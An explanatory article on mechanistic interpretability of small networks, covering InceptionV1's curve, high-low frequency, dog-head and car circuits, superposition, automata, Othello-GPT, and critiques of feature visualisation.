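# What small neural networks learn inside: edge and part detectors, board states and text automata

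## The models studied and the terms used to describe them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. It is needed because nobody writes a network's steps by hand. Engineers choose the layout and a training rule, and training then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The resulting network may work extremely well, but training doesn't provide an explanation of how it works.

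Much of the most detailed work in the field concerns small networks: an image classifier from 2014, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and small language models trained on general text or Python code. In each case, researchers ask whether the network contains parts that a person can name, such as a curve detector, a representation of a square on the board, or a record that a quotation is open, and what evidence would settle the question.

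### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Training adjusts the weights. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. With weights of 1 and −2 and no constant, the inputs 3 and 2 give an activation of 3 − 4 = −1.

Networks then apply a nonlinear function to that sum. The simplest common one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron above outputs 0. With inputs of 3 and 1, it would output 1. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

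A layer is a group of neurons that operate in parallel, and their activations form a vector. A layer of three neurons might output (2, 0, 1), which the next layer takes as input.

Image networks add the convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, sliding the weights −1 and 1 along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 9, 9 gives the sums 0, 9, 0, so these weights act as a crude edge detector. In these networks, "neuron" usually means one set of sliding weights, with an activation at each position. The label 4e:55, for instance, refers to unit 55 of layer 4e.

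The other models here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, the pieces that it treats as single symbols. A language model may receive "unbelievable" as the tokens "un", "believ" and "able", while in Othello each move is one token. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. If the stream holds (1, 0) and a layer outputs (0, 2), the next layer receives (1, 2).

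Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head (a layer has several) computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head scores that position and every earlier one by taking the dot product of the updated position's query with each key. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then sums the values in those proportions. When updating "it" in "The cat slept because it", a head might give "cat" a share of 0.9, so most of what the head adds to the stream at "it" comes from "cat".

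The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It maps the stream onto a larger set of neurons, applies a ReLU or a smoother function such as the GELU, and maps the result back. For example, one neuron might be active only where the stream encodes both that the text is code and that the last token was a bracket.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write a transformer layer in two steps. With x for the stream, a₁ to a₈ for eight attention heads, and a rescaling step left out, these are:

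h = x + a₁(x) + … + a₈(x)

new x = h + MLP(h)

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore split any weighted sum of the stream's entries exactly into the contributions of each head and each MLP layer.

### Four small models

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, wanted a network that needed little computation to run, and designed most versions to stay within 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. Their layer-by-layer counts of parameters (weights and constants) add up to about 6.8 million, which was small even then. The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) gives 7 million for GoogLeNet, 138 million for VGG-19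 and 60 million for AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with a legal move, but not to win. The four centre squares start out occupied, which leaves 60 possible moves and a vocabulary of 60 tokens. The model receives A4 as token 4 and H6 as token 58, without being told that the tokens stand for squares on a grid or that C4 lies below B4. One version learned from records of championship games. Later researchers mostly use a version that learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

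In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, to make the work easier to repeat.

The last entry is a family of transformers that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained on Python code at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand.

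| Model | Training data | Layout | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (2014) | ImageNet photographs | 22 layers with weights, mostly convolutions | about 7 million parameters |
| Othello-GPT (2022) | Othello move lists | 8 layers, 8 heads each, stream of 512 numbers | about 25 million parameters |
| Anthropic's one-layer transformer (2023) | general text | 1 attention block, 1 MLP layer of 512 neurons, stream of 128 | about 131,000 weights in the MLP layer |
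| OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) | Python code | mostly 8 layers with a stream of 2,048 | down to 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero |

The figure for Othello-GPT comes from *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which gives 25.3 million parameters for a copy with one extra token for a passed turn. Nearly all of these parameters are in the model's eight layers. Each layer has about 3.1 million weights, in four attention matrices of 512 × 512 and two MLP matrices of 512 × 2,048. The Anthropic figure comes from the same kind of calculation, using two matrices of 128 × 512.

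"Small" refers partly to these counts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the most capable systems as having billions of weights and the sparse models as much smaller. The subject matter can also be small. Othello-GPT has nearly four times as many parameters as InceptionV1, but its whole domain is 64 squares and one rule for turning discs.

Researchers start with small models for different reasons. Li and colleagues wanted to be able to check any claim about what the network stores, and they could do so because a short program can compute the real board after any list of moves. They also wanted a game with far too many possible courses to memorise. Bricken and colleagues were worried that the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with a network's size. They picked one layer because earlier work had already found a way to analyse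 a one-layer transformer without MLP neurons, and adding those neurons gave what they regarded as about the simplest language model that nobody understood. Some of this work also involves following individual weights by hand, which takes less labour in a small model. The drawback is that the findings may not apply to larger models.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The usual terms for what researchers find inside neural networks go back to *Zoom In*, an OpenAI essay in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

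A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the layer's activations are (2, 0, 1), the direction (0.5, 0, 0.5) has an activation of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The simplest direction is a single neuron. For example, (1, 0, 0) gives the first neuron's activation. A feature is a direction whose activation tracks some property of the input that a person can describe, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the essay's glossary, a feature is any number that depends on the input, and the describable ones are called "meaningful", but the narrower definition is more convenient.

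A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation. For example, if a unit for circles has positive weights from several units for curves, arranged around a ring, then those units and weights form a circuit for detecting circles. A claim about a circuit can be refuted in a way that a loose description of a network's behaviour cannot, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

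Olah and colleagues borrowed the format from Theodor Schwann, who set out cell theory in three claims in 1839 and got the third badly wrong. Their own third claim, universality, was also their least secure, and they said they had only anecdotal evidence for it. They thought circuits research could survive without it, though researchers might then have to limit themselves to a few important models and learn each one from scratch. Others have questioned the first claim. Nanda and colleagues called the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, controversial and not conclusively supported, though they offered new evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient way to describe them after the fact.

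A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five things feeds another that responds to five things, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For example, a layer with two units, whose values may be negative, can store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the layer holds (1, 0). The activations along the three directions are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero,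 which recovers the features exactly. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), the activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features come out at half strength. Superposition therefore causes few errors as long as the features rarely occur together. Large layers can store many more features this way, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other but for exponentially many at nearly right angles.

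A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example. One neuron, which can only be on or off, helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different token. If it is on in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and gives the other three equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing here is spread over several neurons. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues gave up on designing models whose neurons each have one meaning and turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination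 of a few features from a long learned list.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as the colour of the disc on E6, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change activations or weights during a run and check whether the output changes as expected. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component by setting it to zero or to its average value.

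### Finite state automata

Some of the structures in language models resemble an older idea from computer science. A finite state automaton is a machine with four ingredients: a finite set of states Q; a finite set of symbols Σ; a transition rule δ, which assigns exactly one next state to every pair of a state and a symbol; and a start state q₀. (Textbooks often add a set of accepting states, for machines that must judge a whole string.) The machine reads one symbol at a time. If it was in state qₜ₋₁ and reads the symbol sₜ, its new state is

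qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, sₜ).

Two states are enough to track whether a quotation is open. Call them "outside" and "inside", start in "outside", and let there be two kinds of symbol, a quotation mark and anything else. The transition rule is then:

| Current state | Next state after a quotation mark | Next state after anything else |
|---|---|---|
| outside | inside | outside |
| inside | outside | inside |

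Given the sentence *She said "yes" twice*, the machine stays in the "outside" state through "She" and "said". The first quotation mark moves it to "inside", where it stays for "yes". The second mark moves it back to "outside", where it stays for "twice". The machine stores only which of the two states it is in, not the words it has read, and that is enough for this task.

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same one, so tracking it takes three states: outside a string, inside single quotes and inside double quotes. Tracking how many nested brackets are open takes a separate state for every depth, so no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting.

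Bricken and colleagues use the term "automata" loosely, and in quotation marks, for groups of features in their one-layer model that trigger one another through the text the model generates. One feature makes a certain token likely, and that token then activates the next feature.

Othello fits the strict definition of an automaton. A state is the contents of the 64 squares plus whose turn it is, the symbols are the 60 moves, and the transition rule places a disc and turns the trapped ones. There are at most 2 × 3⁶⁴ such states, around 7 × 10³⁰, which is too many for any network to store as a list. Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. For Othello, that process is this automaton. A network has a board-state representation if a probe can read the contents of every square from its activations. Researchers disagree about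 whether that is enough for a world model, or whether the internal board must also change from move to move as the transition rule requires and determine which moves the network predicts.

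## What single units in an image classifier respond to

A researcher can study a unit in a network much as a physiologist studies a nerve cell, by presenting many images and recording which ones raise its activation. The researcher does not have to know the network's weights. Researchers have applied this method most thoroughly to InceptionV1.

### Edges and curves

Units in the first layer are easy to interpret because their weights act directly on pixels, so the weights can be displayed as a small picture of the pattern that excites the unit. Most of these units are either colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets another, or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at a particular angle. A Gabor filter responds only if the edge falls at the right place within its window. It usually has a partner with the same weights but opposite signs, which responds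 at the positions the first one misses. Such filters appear in the first layer of many image networks, and few researchers dispute what they detect.

Researchers begin to disagree a few layers further in. Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors as a test case because these lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in layer 3b (mixed3b). Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in one orientation. It responds a little more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or if short lines stick out at right angles to it. The network learned these detectors although it was trained only to name the object in a photograph.

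Olah and colleagues support the label "curve detector" with four response tests. One of them, feature visualisation, uses optimised images. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues for this method over searching through photographs, because photographs mix what activates a unit with things that happen to accompany it. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. In an optimised image, every change from the noise was made because it raised the activation.

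Optimising images to excite the curve units reliably produces curves, even when researchers add a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another. For other units, the diversity term can change what the unit seems to detect. An optimised image for unit 143 of layer 4a had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. The photographs that excited the unit also suggested that it responds to fur-like texture, with or without eyes. One showed a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture.

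The OpenAI researchers also tested unit 3b:379 on photographs from ImageNet. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so its output is above zero in only 11% of cases. Many of the images that activate it most are of clocks. To rule out that it detects clocks, the researchers traced which parts of each image activated the unit and found that they were the curved edges. One of them also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation.

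Strong activations are very rare, and the team estimated that most of the images the researcher labelled as curves would produce a weak activation or none. The team weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 in 1% of cases counts for 5, and an activation of 20 in 10% of cases counts for 2. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they found faint curves in many of the images labelled as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but the clearest evidence that the unit detects curves comes from its strongest responses, which are a small part of its activity.

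Drawn curves need no labelling, because the researcher sets their radius and orientation exactly. Some simple drawings raised the activation of curve units to as much as 24 standard deviations above their ImageNet average. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and fill had little effect. They responded less to angles than to curves, but the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner off. One weakness was that some changes in curvature or orientation too small for a person to notice shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

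In the remaining test, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve unit. The unit's activation fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve on either side of its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the activation of the next unit in the family rose. The ten units are unevenly spaced across 360 degrees, and other units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill the gaps. The rotation results are good evidence that the ten units detect rotated versions of one feature. This pattern would be an odd coincidence if each unit really responded to something else that tends to appear with curves.

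Olah and colleagues concede that this evidence doesn't rule out a rare second kind of image that also excites the units. It does limit how common or strong such a response could be.

### Surprising units and mixed units

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other. Researchers came across them while cataloguing the network's early layers and had not expected to find such a feature. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers find only the features they would guess in advance, such as curves.

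Some units respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Researchers tested them in much the same way as curve detectors. Images optimised to excite the units kept this contrast even with a diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from one another. The photographs that excited the units often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others had a change of texture but no object boundary at the crucial place, as with the lettering of a watermark, so the researchers distinguish these units from boundary detectors. They also generated patterns that varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and the family together covered the full circle.

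The evidence is weaker for more complex features. Olah and colleagues describe a unit deeper in the network that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its optimised image arranges the parts of a dog's head in an impossible way, but the photographs that excite it are of dog heads. A 3D model can supply artificial heads seen from different angles. But a curve has only a few properties to vary, while a dog's head also varies in breed, fur, lighting and expression, which makes too many combinations to draw. The researchers acknowledge that some of these tests take a lot of effort for such features, and they rely more on the weights instead.

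Unit 4e:55 is polysemantic. With a diversity term, the images optimised to activate it included cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit detects some subtle shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, because the images clearly show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common.

The response tests found the mixture in this case, but the result casts doubt on testing one unit at a time. If the network spreads its car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, a complete list of what excites each unit will still have no separate entry for cars. *Feature Visualization* reported that randomly chosen combinations of units also often seem to have a meaning, though less often than single units do.

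### Can optimised images mislead?

Feature visualisation has attracted the most criticism of the four tests, partly because optimising pixels freely produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore constrain the image, for instance by blurring it or by shifting and rotating it slightly between steps, so that only robust patterns remain. *Feature Visualization* points out that a strong constraint, such as a second network trained to produce realistic images, makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the constraint.

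Experiments can measure whether the resulting pictures help people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave people reference images for a unit of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that optimised images show what causes a unit to respond. They covered different parts of the same photograph with a grey or coloured square and asked which of the two versions excited the unit more. Guessing scores 50% in both tasks.

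| Task | Optimised references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Choose between two covered versions of one photograph (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Optimised images do carry information, but no more than photographs do, and the second task suggests that they give no special insight into causes. In the first task, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and people did not score significantly higher on units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones.

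The pattern also holds in networks other than InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, and people scored higher with photographs than with optimised images in every network. Scores with photographs were around 80%, but they fell sharply when the researchers chose test photographs with less extreme activations. A label that fits only the few images that activate a unit most strongly is therefore poor evidence of how the unit ordinarily behaves.

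These scores may even overstate how well the reference images explain a unit. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people can sometimes solve the task by grouping similar pictures, without being able to say what the unit detects. For example, if every low-activation image shows corn, a person can pick the test photograph that doesn't. The paper therefore adds a control that replaces the high-activation images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, people should do no better than chance with this control.

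Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, make a more basic complaint. They set out to build a network whose optimised images have nothing to do with its normal behaviour, and succeeded. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The researchers add a classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation, and three further units. With k standing for a large constant, the arithmetic amounts to this:

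B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For an image being optimised, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. In photographs, unit A therefore responds to feathers, but its optimised image shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a variant, they made the optimised images show the Mona Lisa.

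Olah's team studied an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, so this shows only that the method can fail. Geirhos and colleagues tested the ordinary network by comparing how it processes photographs of a class and the image optimised for that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so an optimised cat image was processed there about as differently from a cat photograph as a pizza photograph was. This is a serious problem for using optimised images to explain units that stand for whole classes. However, the test used only images optimised for units in the last layer, where optimisation has to work back through the entire network. It did not cover curve detectors, which sit a few layers from the pixels.

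Their third argument is mathematical. An optimised image approximates the input at which a unit's activation is highest, but knowing where a function peaks reveals very little about the rest of it. For example, two units may both output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1, and rise steadily in between, yet at 0.5 one may output 0.1 and the other 0.9. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing only the highest and lowest points does not guarantee better predictions of other activations than always guessing the midpoint.

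The evidence for curve detectors never came only from inputs that maximise activation. Drawn curves, rotated photographs and hand-sorted images all sample activations well below the maximum, and the theorem does not apply when those measurements are available. Olah and colleagues had already advised combining optimised images with dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues endorse that advice and recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas, not to confirm them, though they add that someone could manipulate the photographs too. The two groups therefore disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. An optimised image by itself still does not establish what causes a unit to respond in normal use.

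Recent work has mostly tried to make the optimised images look more natural. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, say that current methods often produce unrecognisable pictures full of repeated patterns, so they match the optimised image to the statistics of real ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises newer methods that search for a text prompt and have an image generator draw the result. These methods work tolerably for a network's final classes, which have names, but lose much of the information for units inside it, so the old trade-off between freedom and realism remains.

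*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area associated with faces, the run with the highest activation did not give the most face-like image, and the paper recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs. This is reasonable for illustration but risky as evidence, because a researcher who expects a face will pick the image that looks most like one.

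### How a unit is built and whether the network uses it

Even perfect tests of a unit's responses would not show how the network computes them. The network could build high-low frequency detectors in at least two ways: by combining smaller detectors that already have a direction, or by placing a general detector of fine detail beside a general detector of smoothness. Either design could give the same responses. The weights fit the second design better, since the same two groups of earlier units, one for high frequencies and one for low, feed all the detectors in different spatial arrangements. For curve detectors, *Curve Circuits* (2021) goes further and sets the weights of a small network by hand, so that its artificial units respond to drawn curves much as the learned ones do.

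A unit could track curves faithfully and still have almost no effect on the network's answer. The weights give partial evidence of whether later layers use a unit's response. Of the 20 units in layer 3b with the strongest connections from high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, which makes sense because the detectors' signal often marks the edge of an object in focus. But a strong connection shows only that one unit can influence another. Measuring how much the classification depends on that connection requires intervening on the network.

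## How an image classifier's weights build curves, dog heads and cars

Beyond the first layer of an image network, a weight multiplies the activation of another unit instead of the value of a pixel. A weight of 0.3 from unit A to unit B means very little until someone has worked out what A and B respond to. The circuit studies of InceptionV1 therefore came after the response tests, and any mistakes in the unit labels carry over into them. When Olah and colleagues followed the weights between units they had already labelled, they found that many of the strongest connections were orderly, though they had expected something messy. A few sets of these connections amount to a recognisable method for detecting a shape.

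### The curve circuit

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found curve units in four successive layers, including the ten detectors in layer 3b. The units in the first layer are small and rough, and some respond to several nested arcs at once. The units in the next layer, 3a, are cleaner but have what the researchers call echoes. For example, a unit that detects arches (∩) also responds weakly to the same curve upside down. The detectors in 3b have no echoes.

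Most of the input to the 3b curve detectors comes from line detectors and early curve detectors in 3a. The connection is a 5×5 convolution, so 25 weights link each 3a unit to each 3b unit. When both units respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along the curve that the 3b unit detects, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The 3b unit therefore responds most when the 3a unit detects short pieces of that curve all along its length.

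Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose these are the weights from an early arch detector to a 3b arch detector:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Row 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An arch passes through the window, and the early detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions the arch crosses. These are the five positions with a weight of 2, so the sum is 5 × 2 = 10. A horizontal line looks a little like the top of a very wide arch, so we assume it gives the early detector an activation of 0.5 at every position in one row. If the line runs along row 2, the sum is 0.5 × (−1 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1) = 2. A line along any other row gives a smaller sum.

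The early detector for the opposite orientation, ∪, widens the gap between the arch and the straight line. In InceptionV1 its weights are negative at every point along the curve, so in this example they are −1 at the same five positions. The arch does not activate this detector, so the arch's total stays at 10. The line resembles a ∪ as much as a ∩, so it activates the detector at 0.5 at the three positions it shares with the curve, which lowers the line's total by 1.5 to 0.5. With a constant of −4, the 3b unit outputs 6 for the arch and 0 for the line, because the ReLU replaces the line's negative sum with 0.

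The negative weights would also explain why the echoes disappear. An upside-down arch weakly excites the early arch detector and strongly excites the early ∪ detector, and the negative weights from the ∪ detector can cancel the arch detector's weak response.

The other curve detectors in 3b use roughly the same pattern, rotated to the orientation each one detects. If an early detector is slightly out of line with the later one, its positive weights are stronger on the side of the curve where the two line up better. Olah and colleagues call a circuit that repeats under rotation equivariant. Someone who has worked out one detector has nearly worked out the rest, which cuts the amount to understand in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

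Layer 4a then uses the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect if the label "curve detector" is right. Unit 4a:406 in this layer looked at first like another upward curve detector, but with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from the side. The researchers who labelled it had to choose between "curve" and "tilted circle", and they admit that in this layer the choice is partly a matter of judgement.

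Later researchers have looked for the same kind of construction without reading the weights by eye. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections while preserving one unit's activations on a chosen set of images. Applied to a circle detector, this left separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, but a shared set for arcs of the same rotation at different sizes. That fits the idea that the network assembles shapes from oriented pieces. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar sequence in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. Line detectors combine into a curve detector, which then combines with other line detectors into a more complex one.

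### A curve network with weights set by hand

InceptionV1 has so many weights that a determined reader, choosing which ones to look at, could probably find support for several explanations. The best way to address this worry is to rebuild the circuit. If the description of the curve circuit is correct, someone should be able to write down the weights from the description alone and get a network that detects curves.

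Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that the OpenAI team used to fill in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers and ending in curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to choose one at a time, so the program had to rely on weight patterns that repeat at different rotations. Gabor filters feed crude line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those in turn feed the final curve detectors. At each step, a unit gets positive weights along the tangents of the shape it should detect.

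*Curve Circuits* then compares the artificial detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves of varying radius and orientation. The artificial units approximate the learned ones across both ranges. Such a match is much harder to achieve by accident than a plausible-looking diagram, and it is the strongest evidence that the researchers had understood the main method.

But the hand-set network does not handle changes of colour and texture as well as the learned one does. The simple algorithm should work best on drawn curves against a plain background, while InceptionV1 has to find curves in photographs of fur and foliage. Some of the weights that the program left out presumably make this possible. The experiment also shows only that the described algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, not that InceptionV1 uses it. The case that it does depends on two findings together, that the hand-built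 network works and that the large weights in the learned network have the same arrangement.

### Dog heads that face left and right

ImageNet has about a hundred classes of dog, so InceptionV1 has many units that respond to dogs. One circuit, which spans four layers, detects a dog's head whether it faces left or right.

The network detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways that span three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the left-facing units have negative weights onto the right-facing units, and vice versa. Later units take positive input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". It is more complex than the simplest solution, which would be to respond to fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement.

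Here is a stripped-down version, again with invented numbers. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left unit = ReLU(L − R)

right unit = ReLU(R − L)

head unit = left unit + right unit

A clear left-facing dog with L = 3 and R = 1 gives the head unit a value of 2, and so does its mirror image. A jumble with L = 3 and R = 3 gives 0. The merged unit responds to either arrangement but not to a mixture of the two, so Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to an XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the real circuit, parts of the head also feed the final units directly, bypassing the left and right pathways, so a jumble would still get some response.

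The weights also vary by position. Units that detect a head joined to a neck have positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the merging step, the positive weights from the left-facing and right-facing units spread out from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

According to Olah, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This kind of failure is predictable from the weights. It is stronger evidence than the response tests that the network uses the detector, because removing a detector with no influence on the answer would not cause errors. The experiment concerns only one unit, though, and is weaker evidence about the pathways before it. Setting the negative weights between the two pathways to zero would test whether they inhibit each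 other. If they do, jumbled heads should then excite the merged unit more.

### Cars stored among the dog detectors

Layer 4c contains a unit that detects cars. Its weights from window detectors are positive at the top of its input area, and its weights from wheel detectors are positive at the bottom. These weights are easy to interpret because a car's windows are above its wheels.

The next layer has no comparable unit. The car unit feeds a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs, which is an instance of superposition observed in the weights of a trained network. These units are polysemantic, responding to both cars and dogs. The network had a clean car detector one layer earlier, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover both as long as cars and dogs seldom appear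 together.

A toy example shows how the recovery could work. Three units A, B and C each detect a different dog feature, and a car adds 1 to all of them. A later car unit computes ReLU(A + B + C − 2), which is 1 for a car (1, 1, 1) and 0 for a picture with one dog feature, such as (1, 0, 0). A later dog unit computes ReLU(A − B − C), which is 1 for that dog and 0 for the car. When the dog and the car appear together, the three units hold (2, 1, 1), so the car unit outputs 2 and the dog unit outputs 0, missing the dog.

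Training may have produced this arrangement because it saves neurons, but the weights alone cannot confirm that. They do show that a clean feature comes first and a mixed one follows. A layer can therefore carry a car feature even though no single unit in it is a dedicated car detector, which matters for anyone hoping to interpret a network unit by unit.

### What the diagrams leave out

The circuits above show only the largest weights between labelled units. They leave out most of the network, and some of these omissions are more worrying than others.

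The most obvious gap is the small weights. Olah and colleagues describe a long tail of minor connections into the curve detectors and don't know what many of them do, though they saw nothing there that suggested a second cause of activation. Small weights can still add up. In the invented example the arch scored 10, and 500 weights of 0.02, all with the same sign and active inputs, would contribute just as much. In practice small weights vary in sign and partly cancel, but the diagram doesn't show how much.

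Explaining curve units by their smooth arcs of positive weights may leave out something important. The units are sensitive to imperceptible changes in a drawn curve, and according to *Curve Detectors*, this sensitivity already appears in the Gabor filters of the second layer. The arc of weights alone would not lead anyone to expect such fragility.

Pruning studies give a rough idea of how much of a network is needed to recognize a whole category. Andrade (2025) removed connections separately for each category and kept an average of 90.9% of the unpruned network's accuracy at an average sparsity of 45.3%, so on average about half of the network was enough for one category. That is far more than the dozen or fewer features in a typical circuit diagram. Much of the rest of the network may keep categories from interfering with each other, and *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories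 in deep neural networks* proposes that the full network needs inhibition for this purpose. The paper also found that the overlap between the circuits for two categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

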